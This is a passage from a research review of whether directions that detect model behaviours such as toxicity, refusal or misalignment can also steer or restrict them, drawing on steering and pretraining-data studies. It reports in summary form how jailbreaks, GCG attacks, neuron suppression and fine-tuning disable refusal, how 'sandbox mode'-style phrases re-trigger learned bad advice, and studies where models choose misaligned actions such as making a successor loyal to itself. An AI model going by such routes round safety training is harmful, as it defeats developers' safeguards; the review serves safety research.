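Other models also give reason to doubt that the angle predicts how easily a behaviour can be controlled. Llama 3.2 1B has a similar angle but refuses questions about invented entities without any steering, and Gemma 2 9B has nearly the same angle as the 2B model but is hard to steer. Checking whether the steering direction also detects the behaviour may be a better test, but so far the evidence for this covers only two behaviours.

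### Pushing at the wrong layer or too late

Researchers often steer a model at the layer where a probe detects the behaviour most accurately. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice on three models that take text, audio and images, with emotion as the behaviour. They steered the models towards joy and used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that the resulting text was joyful.

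In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the probe was most accurate at the last of 28 layers. Pushing there raised the probability of joy by 0.02, as did pushing in a random direction. Pushing at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and pushing at four layers together raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues report that the effect was 26 times as large away from the probe's best layer, but this compares four layers with one. The ratio between single layers is about seven.

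In all three models, steering worked best about halfway to three-quarters of the way through the layers, while the best layer for probing ranged from an early one to the last. The pattern is least certain in the third model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, where steering at four layers had no reliable effect, so its best steering layer could be due to chance. Probe accuracy was still some guide to where steering would work, since its correlation with the steering effect across layers was between 0.36 and 0.55.

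Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much processing remains after each layer. In the Qwen model, words for the target emotion entered the 50 most likely next tokens only at around layer 23. Before that, a probe can already detect the emotion, but the next word is not yet settled. At the last layer, the probe reads the result of all the processing, but a push can no longer affect any of it. A push at the last layer can still work when the direction happens to match particular words, as it did for the GPT-2 toxicity probe.

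Steering can also come too late in the answer. Liu studied mistakes in medical reasoning that a probe could detect with 71.6 per cent accuracy after the model had finished its answer. Before the model began to write, accuracy was only 54.4 per cent, where chance was 50. The signal seems to build up while the model reasons, so by the time a developer can detect a mistake, the model may already have written it. But timing can't fully explain why steering failed, because vectors built from activations at the end of the question didn't help either.

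### Detecting something that merely accompanies the behaviour

A direction can also fail to control a behaviour because it detects something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it. The betting study is probably an example. Walsh and Barkett found that bets were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation that a prompt lay further along their direction. After they controlled for features of the prompt, such as the topic and the sum of money, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. They also compared matched pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was settled. Within these pairs, the difference along the direction had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in the bet.

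As a positive control, they asked the model whether an outcome was settled, which their direction should affect if it affects anything. A strong push along the direction raised the share of "settled" answers from 14 to 20 per cent, and the opposite push lowered it to 12. An equally small effect on bets would have been hard to see, so the control leaves some doubt about whether the direction affects them.

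The difference of means for invented entities may have had the same problem. Galeone and colleagues found that the words it favoured most had no common theme, and they suspect it captured differences in how the prompts were built. The detector picked up familiarity to some extent, since other detectors in the same model also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones. But the part of a difference of means that detects best may not be the part that affects the answer.

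### When the direction is also needed for the task

Liu's medical study is the most detailed case in which steering may have failed because the direction overlaps with useful abilities. Llama 3.1 8B answered each exam question ten times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. Liu called a long wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. These mistakes looked correctable, since the model usually answered those questions correctly.

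Detection was modest, because always guessing that a mistake was of some other kind would have been right 66.7 per cent of the time. Liu tried 29 configurations of fixed steering vectors on 1,273 test questions, including vectors from the probe, steering at up to five layers and sets of up to five directions. None reliably raised accuracy. With vectors aimed at the particular kind of mistake, accuracy changed by −0.2 points (95 per cent interval −2.8 to 2.4). The probe's confidence about a question was also uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002).

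In the conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering was strong enough to change between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers, but it made right answers wrong at least as often as it made wrong answers right.

Liu's explanation is that the signal overlaps with the computation the task requires. For each of three kinds of mistake, Liu subtracted the average activation for that mistake from the average for correct answers. About 88 per cent of each resulting vector lay along a direction common to all three. Pushing along this common direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The task apparently depends on something that lies along the overthinking direction.

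The damage from removing the direction is better evidence than the 88 per cent. All three vectors start from the average for correct answers, so they would overlap even if the mistakes had little in common. When Liu shuffled the labels of the mistakes, the common part still averaged 63 per cent. Liu acknowledges that the removal result could mean either that the overthinking signal shares a direction with useful computation or that the direction is itself part of correct reasoning.

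Steering might also fail here for the simpler reason that no single vector points towards the right answer to every question, since one wrong answer should have been option B and another option D. Adding the same vector every time can help only if it improves the reasoning in general. Refusal and toxicity don't have this problem, because the developer wants the same change in every case. We therefore can't infer from the medical result that a toxicity direction with the same overlap would also fail.

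### Pushes that were too weak

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report the most complete failure to control a behaviour using the direction that detects it. They trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They then pushed along the detecting direction at six strengths, but this corrected none of the wrong answers in any model.

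This evidence is weaker than it looks. The probes were poor, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output was a better detector. The push was applied to only one layer, at the position just before the answer. It is also suspicious that the push corrected no answers, because a push strong enough to change many answers should make a few of them right by accident, as it did in the medical study. Roy and colleagues say they can't tell whether their direction was only a correlate or the intervention was badly calibrated.

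The test also requires more than control of a propensity. GPT-2 Small answered 13 per cent of the questions correctly and probably hadn't learned most of the other answers. Steering against hallucination couldn't supply the missing answers. At most, it could make the model answer "I don't know", which wouldn't count as a correction.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) shows that a stronger intervention can recover some control. Jia and Mu planted errors in Gemma 2 9B's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answers, and let the model continue. The model could ignore an error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. Probes predicted the outcome better than always guessing the most common one. For errors that the model followed, the best linear probe had an AUC of 0.78.

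In 11,556 generated continuations, steering along one direction that detects the behaviour did no better than steering along random directions. Jia and Mu then steered along eight directions at once, taken from the weights of a probe. At the strongest setting, this changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases (24.6 per cent) where the model had followed the error, compared with at most 5 per cent for a single direction. Cases where the model had ignored the error hardly changed.

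The 24.6 per cent figure has a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 37 per cent. It is also the highest result from 66 combinations of directions and strengths, so a new sample would probably give a lower one. Still, the change from one direction to eight is relevant to interpreting other failures, because a behaviour may depend on several directions, and a test using only one would then miss most of the available control.

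Steering also gave partial control over empathy. Jisun steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards sharing the other person's feelings, and a classifier scored the replies from 0 to 2. The score rose by 0.29 in Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.05 in Gemma 2 9B. Qwen's replies to emotional prompts normally scored 1.10 points higher than its replies to neutral ones, so the increase from steering was about 26 per cent of that difference. The equivalent figures were 8 per cent for Llama and 4 per cent for Gemma.

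Jisun tripled the strength of the push on Gemma, and the text changed much more, but the empathy score never rose by more than 0.04, so the push was not simply too weak. The Qwen result is less certain than it looks from the classifier scores. One of two language models used as judges also scored empathy as higher, but the other did not. A panel of six people couldn't settle the matter because they did little better than chance on calibration pairs with known answers.

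### Detectors that steer badly

These failures could be specific to the behaviours that researchers chose. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to detect the concept in a text and make the model include it in a reply. A language model gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. A zero on any of the three made the overall score zero.

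| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. So a direction that detects a concept accurately is not necessarily the best one for steering it.

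A small example shows how a perfect detector can be a poor steering vector. Suppose that a model stores toxicity in one number, mixed with a signal about the topic, and stores a faint copy of the topic signal in another:

x₁ = toxicity + topic

x₂ = 0.1 × topic

The combination x₁ − 10x₂ equals toxicity, so a probe with weights (1, −10) detects it perfectly. If the later layers respond to x₁, the direction that controls toxicity is (1, 0). The two directions are 84 degrees apart, with a cosine of 1/√101, or about 0.1. Pushing one unit along the probe's direction changes x₁ by only 0.1 and x₂ by almost 1, so it mostly disturbs the topic signal. If both groups of texts cover the same topics, the difference of means is also (1, 0), so it would steer well.

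In this example the model uses its representation of toxicity in the simplest possible way, but the direction that detects toxicity is almost at right angles to the one that controls it. So a wide angle doesn't prove that a model makes no use of what a probe detects. This can't fully explain the result for the invented entities, though, because the detector that failed there was the difference of means.

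Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction by training for detection and steering together. It detected as well as the other two methods and steered more than twice as well as the difference of means. Part of the gap in the benchmark therefore comes from how researchers choose the direction.

These results date from early 2025, and Liu lists later reports of the same gap in other settings. In clinical triage, Basu and colleagues (2026) could detect hazards from a model's activations with an AUC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to use this information. Another group could tell from models' activations, with an AUC of 0.99, when the models should call a tool, but the models still didn't call it. Nadaf (2026) reports the opposite case, where steering changes behaviours that no probe can detect.

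### Harmful requests and the decision to refuse

Refusal is the standard example of a behaviour that a single direction both detects and controls. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between models' mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing. Galeone and colleagues also cite Kazemi and colleagues (2026), who bypassed the safety training of seven models by suppressing one neuron in each. The same neuron detected harmful requests about as well as a dedicated safety classifier. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, whereas the failed steering tests used models with at most about 9 billion.

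However, a model mostly refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two could represent either the harm in the request or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for each. Pushing along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of the harm.

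The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals explains how a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A developer who monitors that signal may therefore still get a warning after an attacker has disabled refusal.

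### What other methods can do with the same representation

Nearly all of these failures involve adding a fixed vector, so they show a limit of that method. A developer could still use the same representation through prompting or training. In the medical study, Liu trained a small nonlinear network to edit the activations, using the same examples of correct and mistaken answers as for the vectors. The network corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. This small gain suggests that a nonlinear edit can use some of the information that adding a vector could not.

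Training can also connect recognition to behaviour even when the angle between their directions suggests that they are separate. Llama 3.2 1B refuses only for invented entities, so some signal about unfamiliar names must affect its refusals, though Galeone and colleagues admit that their directions don't show how. They also compared Gemma 2 2B before and after post-training. The output-weight directions hardly changed, but the activations moved along them. In the base model, activations for real entities lay further towards the cautious openings than those for invented ones, and post-training reversed this order. The post-trained model still fabricated most of the time, so the reversal was not enough to control the behaviour.

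Prompting had the best average steering score in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, followed by a fine-tuning method that scored 0.741. But this doesn't show that prompting works through the direction that a probe reads, and prompting doesn't always work. Liu tried ten prompts on the medical questions, and the best raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points but took ten times as much computation.

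A developer can also use a detector to restrict a behaviour without changing the model, by withholding the outputs it flags. Liu used a probe to decide which of a model's medical answers to give. When the model answered only the 60 per cent of questions with the highest reliability scores from the probe, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3 per cent. For toxicity, a developer could block a flagged reply or generate another one. Filtering works even if the direction that detects a behaviour does not control it, but only while the developer runs the model.

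## Changing what the model learns about a behaviour, then trying to restrict it

To test whether a clearer representation makes a behaviour easier to restrict, researchers have to change what the model learns and then try to restrict the behaviour. Steering can't test this because it doesn't change the representation the model learned in training. Researchers have changed what models learn by adding, removing, rewriting or labelling examples of the behaviour in the training text. In several of these experiments, models with some exposure to the behaviour were easier to restrict than models with none. But none of the experiments changed only the representation, and some did not measure it.

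### Rare features in a toy transformer

Li and colleagues started with a case small enough to control completely. They generated the training data from three cyclic Markov chains, which step through the same four symbols in different repeating orders. Each chain yields four distinct sequences, and they counted each of the 12 sequences as a feature. The model was a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of only four dimensions, so the features had to overlap. They varied how much data one chain contributed relative to the other two, trained ten models on each mix, and used probes to find the features' directions.

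Features of rarer chains were more entangled, meaning that their largest absolute cosine with any other feature was higher. Entanglement averaged about 0.8 for features of the common chains, and it fell towards that level for the rare features as their chain contributed more data. This fits the first half of the hypothesis, that more toxic text gives toxicity a direction of its own.

The toy model is weak evidence about control because Li and colleagues did not steer it. It also has so few dimensions that even the common features would be hard to change separately. A real residual stream has far more dimensions, so a feature's rarity may matter less there.

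### Adding forum posts to clean text

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from scratch on six mixes of text, twice for each mix. Every mix had the same amount of C4, a web corpus filtered to remove toxic and low-quality pages. They added enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the data. They included 25 per cent to find where the benefit ends, and do not recommend using that much. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* had already found that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at recognising toxicity and, in most domains, at answering questions. Li and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a developer also tries to suppress the model's toxicity.

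There is some evidence that the toxic posts sharpened the model's representation of toxicity, but it is limited. Li and colleagues fitted a separate toxicity probe to each of the 384 attention heads in the clean model and in the model trained with 25 per cent toxic data. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the second model (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.18). The second model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which probably matters more because their steering method acts only on the 30 best heads. They also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 of these were toxic in the clean model, compared with 11 in the model trained on toxic data.

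The paper reports no probe results for the model trained with 10 per cent toxic data, which was the easiest to steer, and it measures entanglement only in the toy model. The claim that toxicity is less entangled in OLMo-1B is therefore an inference from slightly better probes.

The effect on steering was much larger. The 10 per cent model started out more toxic than the clean one, but with about the same increase in prediction loss, steering brought its ToxiGen score to 8.2 and the clean model's to 19.8. The two models scored about the same on RealToxicityPrompts. At every steering strength, ToxiGen scores fell as the toxic share rose to 10 per cent. Above that share, they rose again but stayed below the clean model's scores.

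Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. On 200 requests, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time against the clean model and 82 per cent against the 10 per cent model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 10 per cent model. That 7.5-point gap could easily be chance with only 200 requests. Strong steering also damaged the 10 per cent model's predictions more than the clean model's.

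### Control methods that never read the representation

Li and colleagues used the probes both to choose which heads to steer and to find the steering directions, so steering should work better on a model with better probes almost by construction. Prompting, supervised fine-tuning and DPO need no probe, so they are a fairer test of whether toxic data makes toxicity easier to restrict. The table gives toxicity after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

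| Toxic share of data | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

With DPO, the advantage of toxic data is large on both sets of prompts, and the losses are nearly the same (2.71 for the clean model and 2.73 for the 10 per cent model). The comparison uses final levels, so the 10 per cent model's higher starting point can't have produced the advantage. With supervised fine-tuning, the advantage is only about 2 points. Prompting falls in between. On RealToxicityPrompts, asking for respectful output barely changed the clean model's score (31.2 before, 31.0 after) but lowered the 10 per cent model's from 46.1 to 24.8.

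Circularity therefore can't explain all of the benefit. Why DPO gained so much more than fine-tuning is less clear. Li and colleagues didn't use data aimed at toxicity for either method. They fine-tuned on general instructions and ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a general set of preferred and rejected replies. The rejected replies may explain the difference. Fine-tuning only shows a model what to write, whereas DPO also shows it what to avoid, and a model that already distinguishes abusive from civil text may learn more from the contrast. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing DPO on data with and without toxic replies among the rejected ones.

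The models' ability to recognise toxic text kept improving up to the largest share of posts, 25 per cent, but steering worked best at 10 per cent and DPO at 10 to 15. If control depended only on how clear the representation was, it should have kept improving too. Perhaps the posts both make the representation clearer and strengthen the propensity for toxicity, and the second effect outweighs the first beyond about 10 per cent. Consistent with this, toxicity without intervention kept rising up to 20 per cent. But the same curve could arise if clarity had no effect and the posts helped in some other way.

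4chan posts differ from C4 in much more than toxicity. They are mostly short and full of slang, so a model trained on both may learn forum posts as a separate kind of text. A prompt or a preference pair could then reduce toxicity by moving the model away from forum style. This wouldn't work in the clean model, where any toxicity comes from ordinary web text. Forum style can't fully explain the results, because moving away from it should only return the 10 per cent model to roughly the clean model's level of toxicity, and DPO took it far below that. Adding toxic text that resembles the clean text in style would show how much of the benefit depends on forum style.

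General ability is a less promising explanation. Li and colleagues compared checkpoints that had seen the same number of tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, was 31.2 per cent for the model trained on clean data and 32.1 per cent for the model trained on data that was 10 per cent toxic. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, so MMLU is a weak measure of ability in models this small, but there is no sign that the toxic data made them much more capable.

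The experiment remains the most direct evidence for the view that clear representation helps, but it covers one behaviour in one small model, with two training runs per mix. Li and colleagues also picked the 10 per cent model for their main comparison after seeing that it steered best. The main limit is that adding toxic text changed both the amount of toxicity in the training data and how clearly the model represented it, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

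### Documents about misbehaving AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on a very different behaviour, using larger models with 6.9 billion parameters. They generated millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The AI misbehaves in one set of documents and behaves well in the other. They added one set or the other to ordinary training text, where it made up about 1 per cent of the total. They trained two more models without these documents, and for one of them they used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI from the ordinary text.

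Then they gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. Choosing at random would score 50 per cent. They repeated the test after giving every model the same post-training with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table covers the 2,671 scenarios they had based the documents on. Its last column shows results for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

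| Training text | Base model | After post-training | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents in the last 9% of training | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents in a final 1% | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
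| Aligned documents in the last 9% of training | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned documents in a final 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The third row resembles the toxicity result. The model whose training data included documents about misaligned AI throughout was worse than the unfiltered model at first (51 against 45 per cent) but better after post-training (27 against 35). It also ended up better on 1,503 other scenarios that the documents didn't cover (19 against 29 per cent).

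Tice and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the effect Li and colleagues described, where early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to target later. The appendix they cite gives no mechanism and reports another unexplained result. This model's misalignment rate fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the last stage before post-training, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. They call the drop unexpected and found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain it. So something was already lowering the rate before post-training began. Midtraining was also when the models first practised multiple-choice questions, so the drop might reflect the test's format more than the model's values.

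The comparison to toxicity has another problem. The safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, and hardly covered deception or power-seeking. If post-training barely targeted these behaviours, it is odd to explain the improvement by saying they had become easier to target.

The two rows below weaken the case for early exposure as a general recipe. When Tice and colleagues added misaligned documents only near the end of training, the models had much higher misalignment rates than the unfiltered model, both before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the rate by 10 points in the unfiltered model and by 22 to 28 points in all three models trained with added misaligned documents. All three were therefore more responsive to post-training, but only one ended with a lower rate than the unfiltered model. The comparison also mixes timing with amount,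 because the model given the documents throughout training received 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the other two received 0.5 billion.

Filtering gave the base model a 14-point advantage, but only 4 points remained after post-training. Aligned documents helped most. Many of them describe an AI that considers the misaligned action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses otherwise, so they also teach a model what misalignment looks like. This fits the view that exposure helps if the example comes with the right response. Adding filtering to aligned documents made little difference, so ordinary web stories about rogue AI seem to have little effect once a model has been trained on aligned documents.

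Tice and colleagues measured only behaviour, so it is unknown whether any of their models represents misalignment more clearly than the others. They have released the models, so other researchers can probe them. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU hours and they ran each condition once, so the published error bars reflect only differences between versions of the prompt. A gap of 8 points between two single runs is at most weak evidence that the conditions differ.

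### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Both experiments added examples of bad behaviour to the rest of the training data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept the subject matter of harmful web pages but changed what a model would learn from them. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and scored each page from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). They rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 so that the text explains the harm. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about the ethics involved.

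The researchers mainly measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Safety tuning after pretraining brought this rate close to zero for every model, so they compared the models after one more round of ordinary training on mathematics problems, which undoes some of the safety tuning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All web pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
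| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| Educational articles added as well | 20.0% |

Removing every page with a trace of harm made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of exposure to unsafe patterns, which left it unable to respond to them. The result agrees with the experiments on toxic posts, though the 5-point rise might not appear again in a second training run.

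The improvements in the other rows are larger but harder to credit to a clearer representation. Training on refusal dialogues teaches a model to refuse, so it would probably refuse more often even if its representation of harm became no clearer. Maini and colleagues wanted the model to represent safe and unsafe text separately, but they tested only its behaviour.

Filtering helped in the experiment on AI documents but hurt slightly here, perhaps because the tests demand different things. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise it as harmful. The scenarios of Tice and colleagues spell out both actions, and the model only has to choose one, so lacking knowledge about the behaviour matters less. When the aim is to make a model unable to answer questions about hazardous subjects, lacking the knowledge may be an advantage.

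### Starting the safety data earlier or later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced the same kinds of data and, unlike the two previous studies, also measured the representation. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten pages and refusals from the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never. They trained each model only on safe text until they added this material.

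In one version of the experiment, they also inserted a special token at about 5 per cent of positions in harmful passages, so the model learned to predict that token wherever text is harmful. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses these predictions while the model writes. At each step, it generates several candidate continuations, checks how likely the token is to come next after each, and discards the half where the token is most likely.

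A linear probe on the last layer separated harmful from safe text best when the safety data was included from the start of training. This advantage was slight without tags and much larger with them. With SafeBeam, the model trained this way was also the safest, as expected if clearer representation makes control easier. With ordinary decoding, starting the safety data after 20 or 60 per cent of training produced the safest base models, and training only on safe text produced the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent worked best.

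So the ranking by clarity matched the ranking by control only for the method that reads the tag. This match looks like the circularity again. A model computes the score for every possible next token, including the tag, as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer. If it learns to predict the tag in harmful text and nowhere else, harmful text becomes linearly separable in that layer almost automatically. The probe detects this separation and SafeBeam uses it, so the two rankings should agree. But Sam and colleagues found the same trend in the first layer and a middle one, where the separation isn't automatic.

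Introducing safety data early did not always give SafeBeam an advantage, either. Against GCG attacks, SafeBeam was most robust in models that first saw the safety data after 20 or 60 per cent of training. With ordinary decoding, the timing made no noticeable difference to how well the attack worked.

The experiment is probably the best evidence so far against a simple version of the causal claim, that a clearer representation always brings more control. It doesn't refute the claim outright, because a model that starts on safety data earlier also sees more of it and learns things in a different order. Sam and colleagues suggest that very early safety data might lead a model to learn shallow rules about harm before it understands the language well. If so, starting early could have improved the representation but reduced control for a separate reason. They point out that more safety data did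 not consistently produce safer models, so the amount alone can't explain the safety results. It could still explain the probe results, which improved steadily as the amount increased.

In an exploratory, unreviewed post, Maruyama and Pace took 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the untrained network to the finished chat model, and built a difference-of-means probe at each to separate harmful from harmless requests. The AUC was already above 0.9 near the start, when the network had learned almost nothing, because the harmful and harmless requests used different words and even random weights preserve information about which words are present. When a language model rewrote the test requests in a different vocabulary, early AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then improved unevenly over training.

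Comparing training mixes with a probe can mislead. Adding forum posts or safety data to the training text could change how a model processes particular words without changing how well it represents harm, and testing the probe on ordinary held-out examples can't show which of the two changed.

Maruyama and Pace also used directions from six of the checkpoints to steer the finished model. The earliest directions broke the text or had no reliable effect on refusals. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest effects of the expected kind, and those from after post-training had much stronger ones. A model may be able to detect harm long before anyone can steer it. However, because every direction was applied to the finished model, the early ones may have failed only because training had since rearranged the activations. One of the strongest shifts in the directions came with supervised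 fine-tuning, which is also when steering became much more effective. Steering each checkpoint with its own direction would separate the two explanations, although a base model refuses too rarely for refusal to be a good measure.

They also found that the average activations for seven kinds of harm, and for harmless requests, moved together at the same points in training. Most of the change at those points was therefore a shift in the whole activation space, not specific to harm. In the experiment with 4chan posts, models with more toxic data had also trained for longer, so part of the difference between their probes might come from the same kind of general shift.

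### Keeping the examples and changing the label

Adding or removing training examples changes both how often a behaviour appears in the data and what the model learns about it. Labels can separate these effects. If two models are trained on the same toxic posts the same number of times, but only one also gets labels marking which posts are toxic, then frequency can't explain a difference in how easily a developer can restrict each model's toxic output.

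Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed two such labels for pretraining in 2023. One is a toxicity score attached to each piece of text, and the other is a plain sentence before the text stating whether it is toxic. When using the model, the developer starts the prompt with the label for harmless text. Li and colleagues tried both labels as alternatives to adding forum posts.

| Method | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
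|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no labels | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Toxicity score | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Sentence label | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

The labels halved toxicity on ToxiGen but hardly reduced it on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering of the 10 per cent model did better on both at a lower loss, but this comparison changes both the kind of data and the way the model is used. The experiment did not label the 4chan posts. Doing so would have shown whether labels add anything when toxic text is plentiful, or whether forum posts are distinctive enough for the model to tell apart without them.

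The harm tag is a label of the same kind. Maini and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 20.0 to 8.4 per cent by adding the tag and SafeBeam, a new decoding method, to their other changes. They also report that the tag worked far better in pretraining than in fine-tuning, with attack success rates of about 8 and 30 per cent. However, the model tagged in fine-tuning had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages, refusals and articles, so their absence may explain much of the gap. The drop from 20.0 to 8.4 is a better estimate of the tag's effect, although it also includes the effect of SafeBeam.

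Tan et al. and Wichers et al. introduced inoculation prompting in 2025 as a way to label bad behaviour during post-training. Developers can use it when they have to fine-tune a model on data that contain some bad behaviour, because the data are otherwise useful or the bad parts are hard to find. They add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to each training example, and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. The idea is that the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes what the model does by default less.

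O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, compared it with a label whose meaning the model learns earlier. Most work on this question uses small models, but theirs had 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. The researchers invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and trained a base model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in this mode and behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, each with a system prompt that placed the model in quarantine. Fine-tuning on such advice usually makes models misbehave in unrelated situations too.

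When tested without the token, the 120-billion-parameter model gave bad advice in 21 per cent of cases and misbehaved in 17 per cent of cases on six broader tests. A model that was fine-tuned with the same system prompts but had never read the documents did so in 49 and 41 per cent of cases. Both models were trained on the same dangerous advice equally often, so the difference must come from what each had learned about the label. An ordinary inoculation prompt, which needs no special documents, reduced bad advice further and did about as well on the broader tests.

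This suggests a more modest version of the first view, which held that representing a behaviour helps to restrict it. A label works only if the model has already learned a meaning for it, and a prompt that asks for dangerous advice can inoculate a model only if the model has some concept of dangerous advice. Without that concept, the model would presumably learn the advice as just another way to answer. But the experiment varied how much the model had learned about the label, and did not establish how clearly the model represented harm.

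The meaning of the label did not fully explain the drop in misbehaviour, either. The researchers also wrote documents that gave the quarantine mode a harmless effect, such as making the AI relate every question to baking. These documents still lowered misbehaviour by an average of 9 points on bad advice and 13 points on the broader tests. Perhaps, once a model has learned to treat a marker as a special context, some of what it learns in that context stays tied to the marker, whatever the marker means.

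The documents themselves also describe misbehaviour, so this method doesn't hold its frequency entirely constant. Ten million tokens of these documents had little effect and 300 million worked best. With 1.8 billion, misbehaviour rose again, from 26 to 38 per cent on bad advice and from 19 to 26 per cent on the broader tests. Similarly, control in the toxicity experiment was best at a moderate share of toxic data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn the described behaviour more readily than the condition attached to it, so beyond some point more documents mostly teach misbehaviour. The method also gave inconsistent results with the 30-billion-parameter model and mixed results with the largest, so the best amount may have to be found again for every model.

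A label can also leave the behaviour easy for a user to trigger. Describing the fine-tuned model as being in "quarantine mode" in the system prompt, in ordinary words and without the special token, raised the rate of bad advice from 21 to 51 per cent. "Simulation mode" raised it to 43 per cent and "sandbox mode" to 38. None of these prompts had produced bad advice before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice. The model had learned the behaviour and tied it only loosely to a context, so phrases that resembled the label could bring it back.

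## Testing whether a restriction lasts, and whether not knowing is safer

Most of the experiments so far measured a behaviour soon after it was restricted. But models usually change afterwards. Developers keep training them to improve their mathematics or add a language, and once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them on any data. Two models may both misbehave in 2 per cent of cases just after a restriction, but after a few thousand more training examples, one may still misbehave in 2 per cent of cases and the other in 30 per cent.

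Controllability therefore has to include durability. One could measure it with a counterpart to the number of preference pairs that a set reduction needs:

N(r) = the fewest further training examples that bring the behaviour back up to level r

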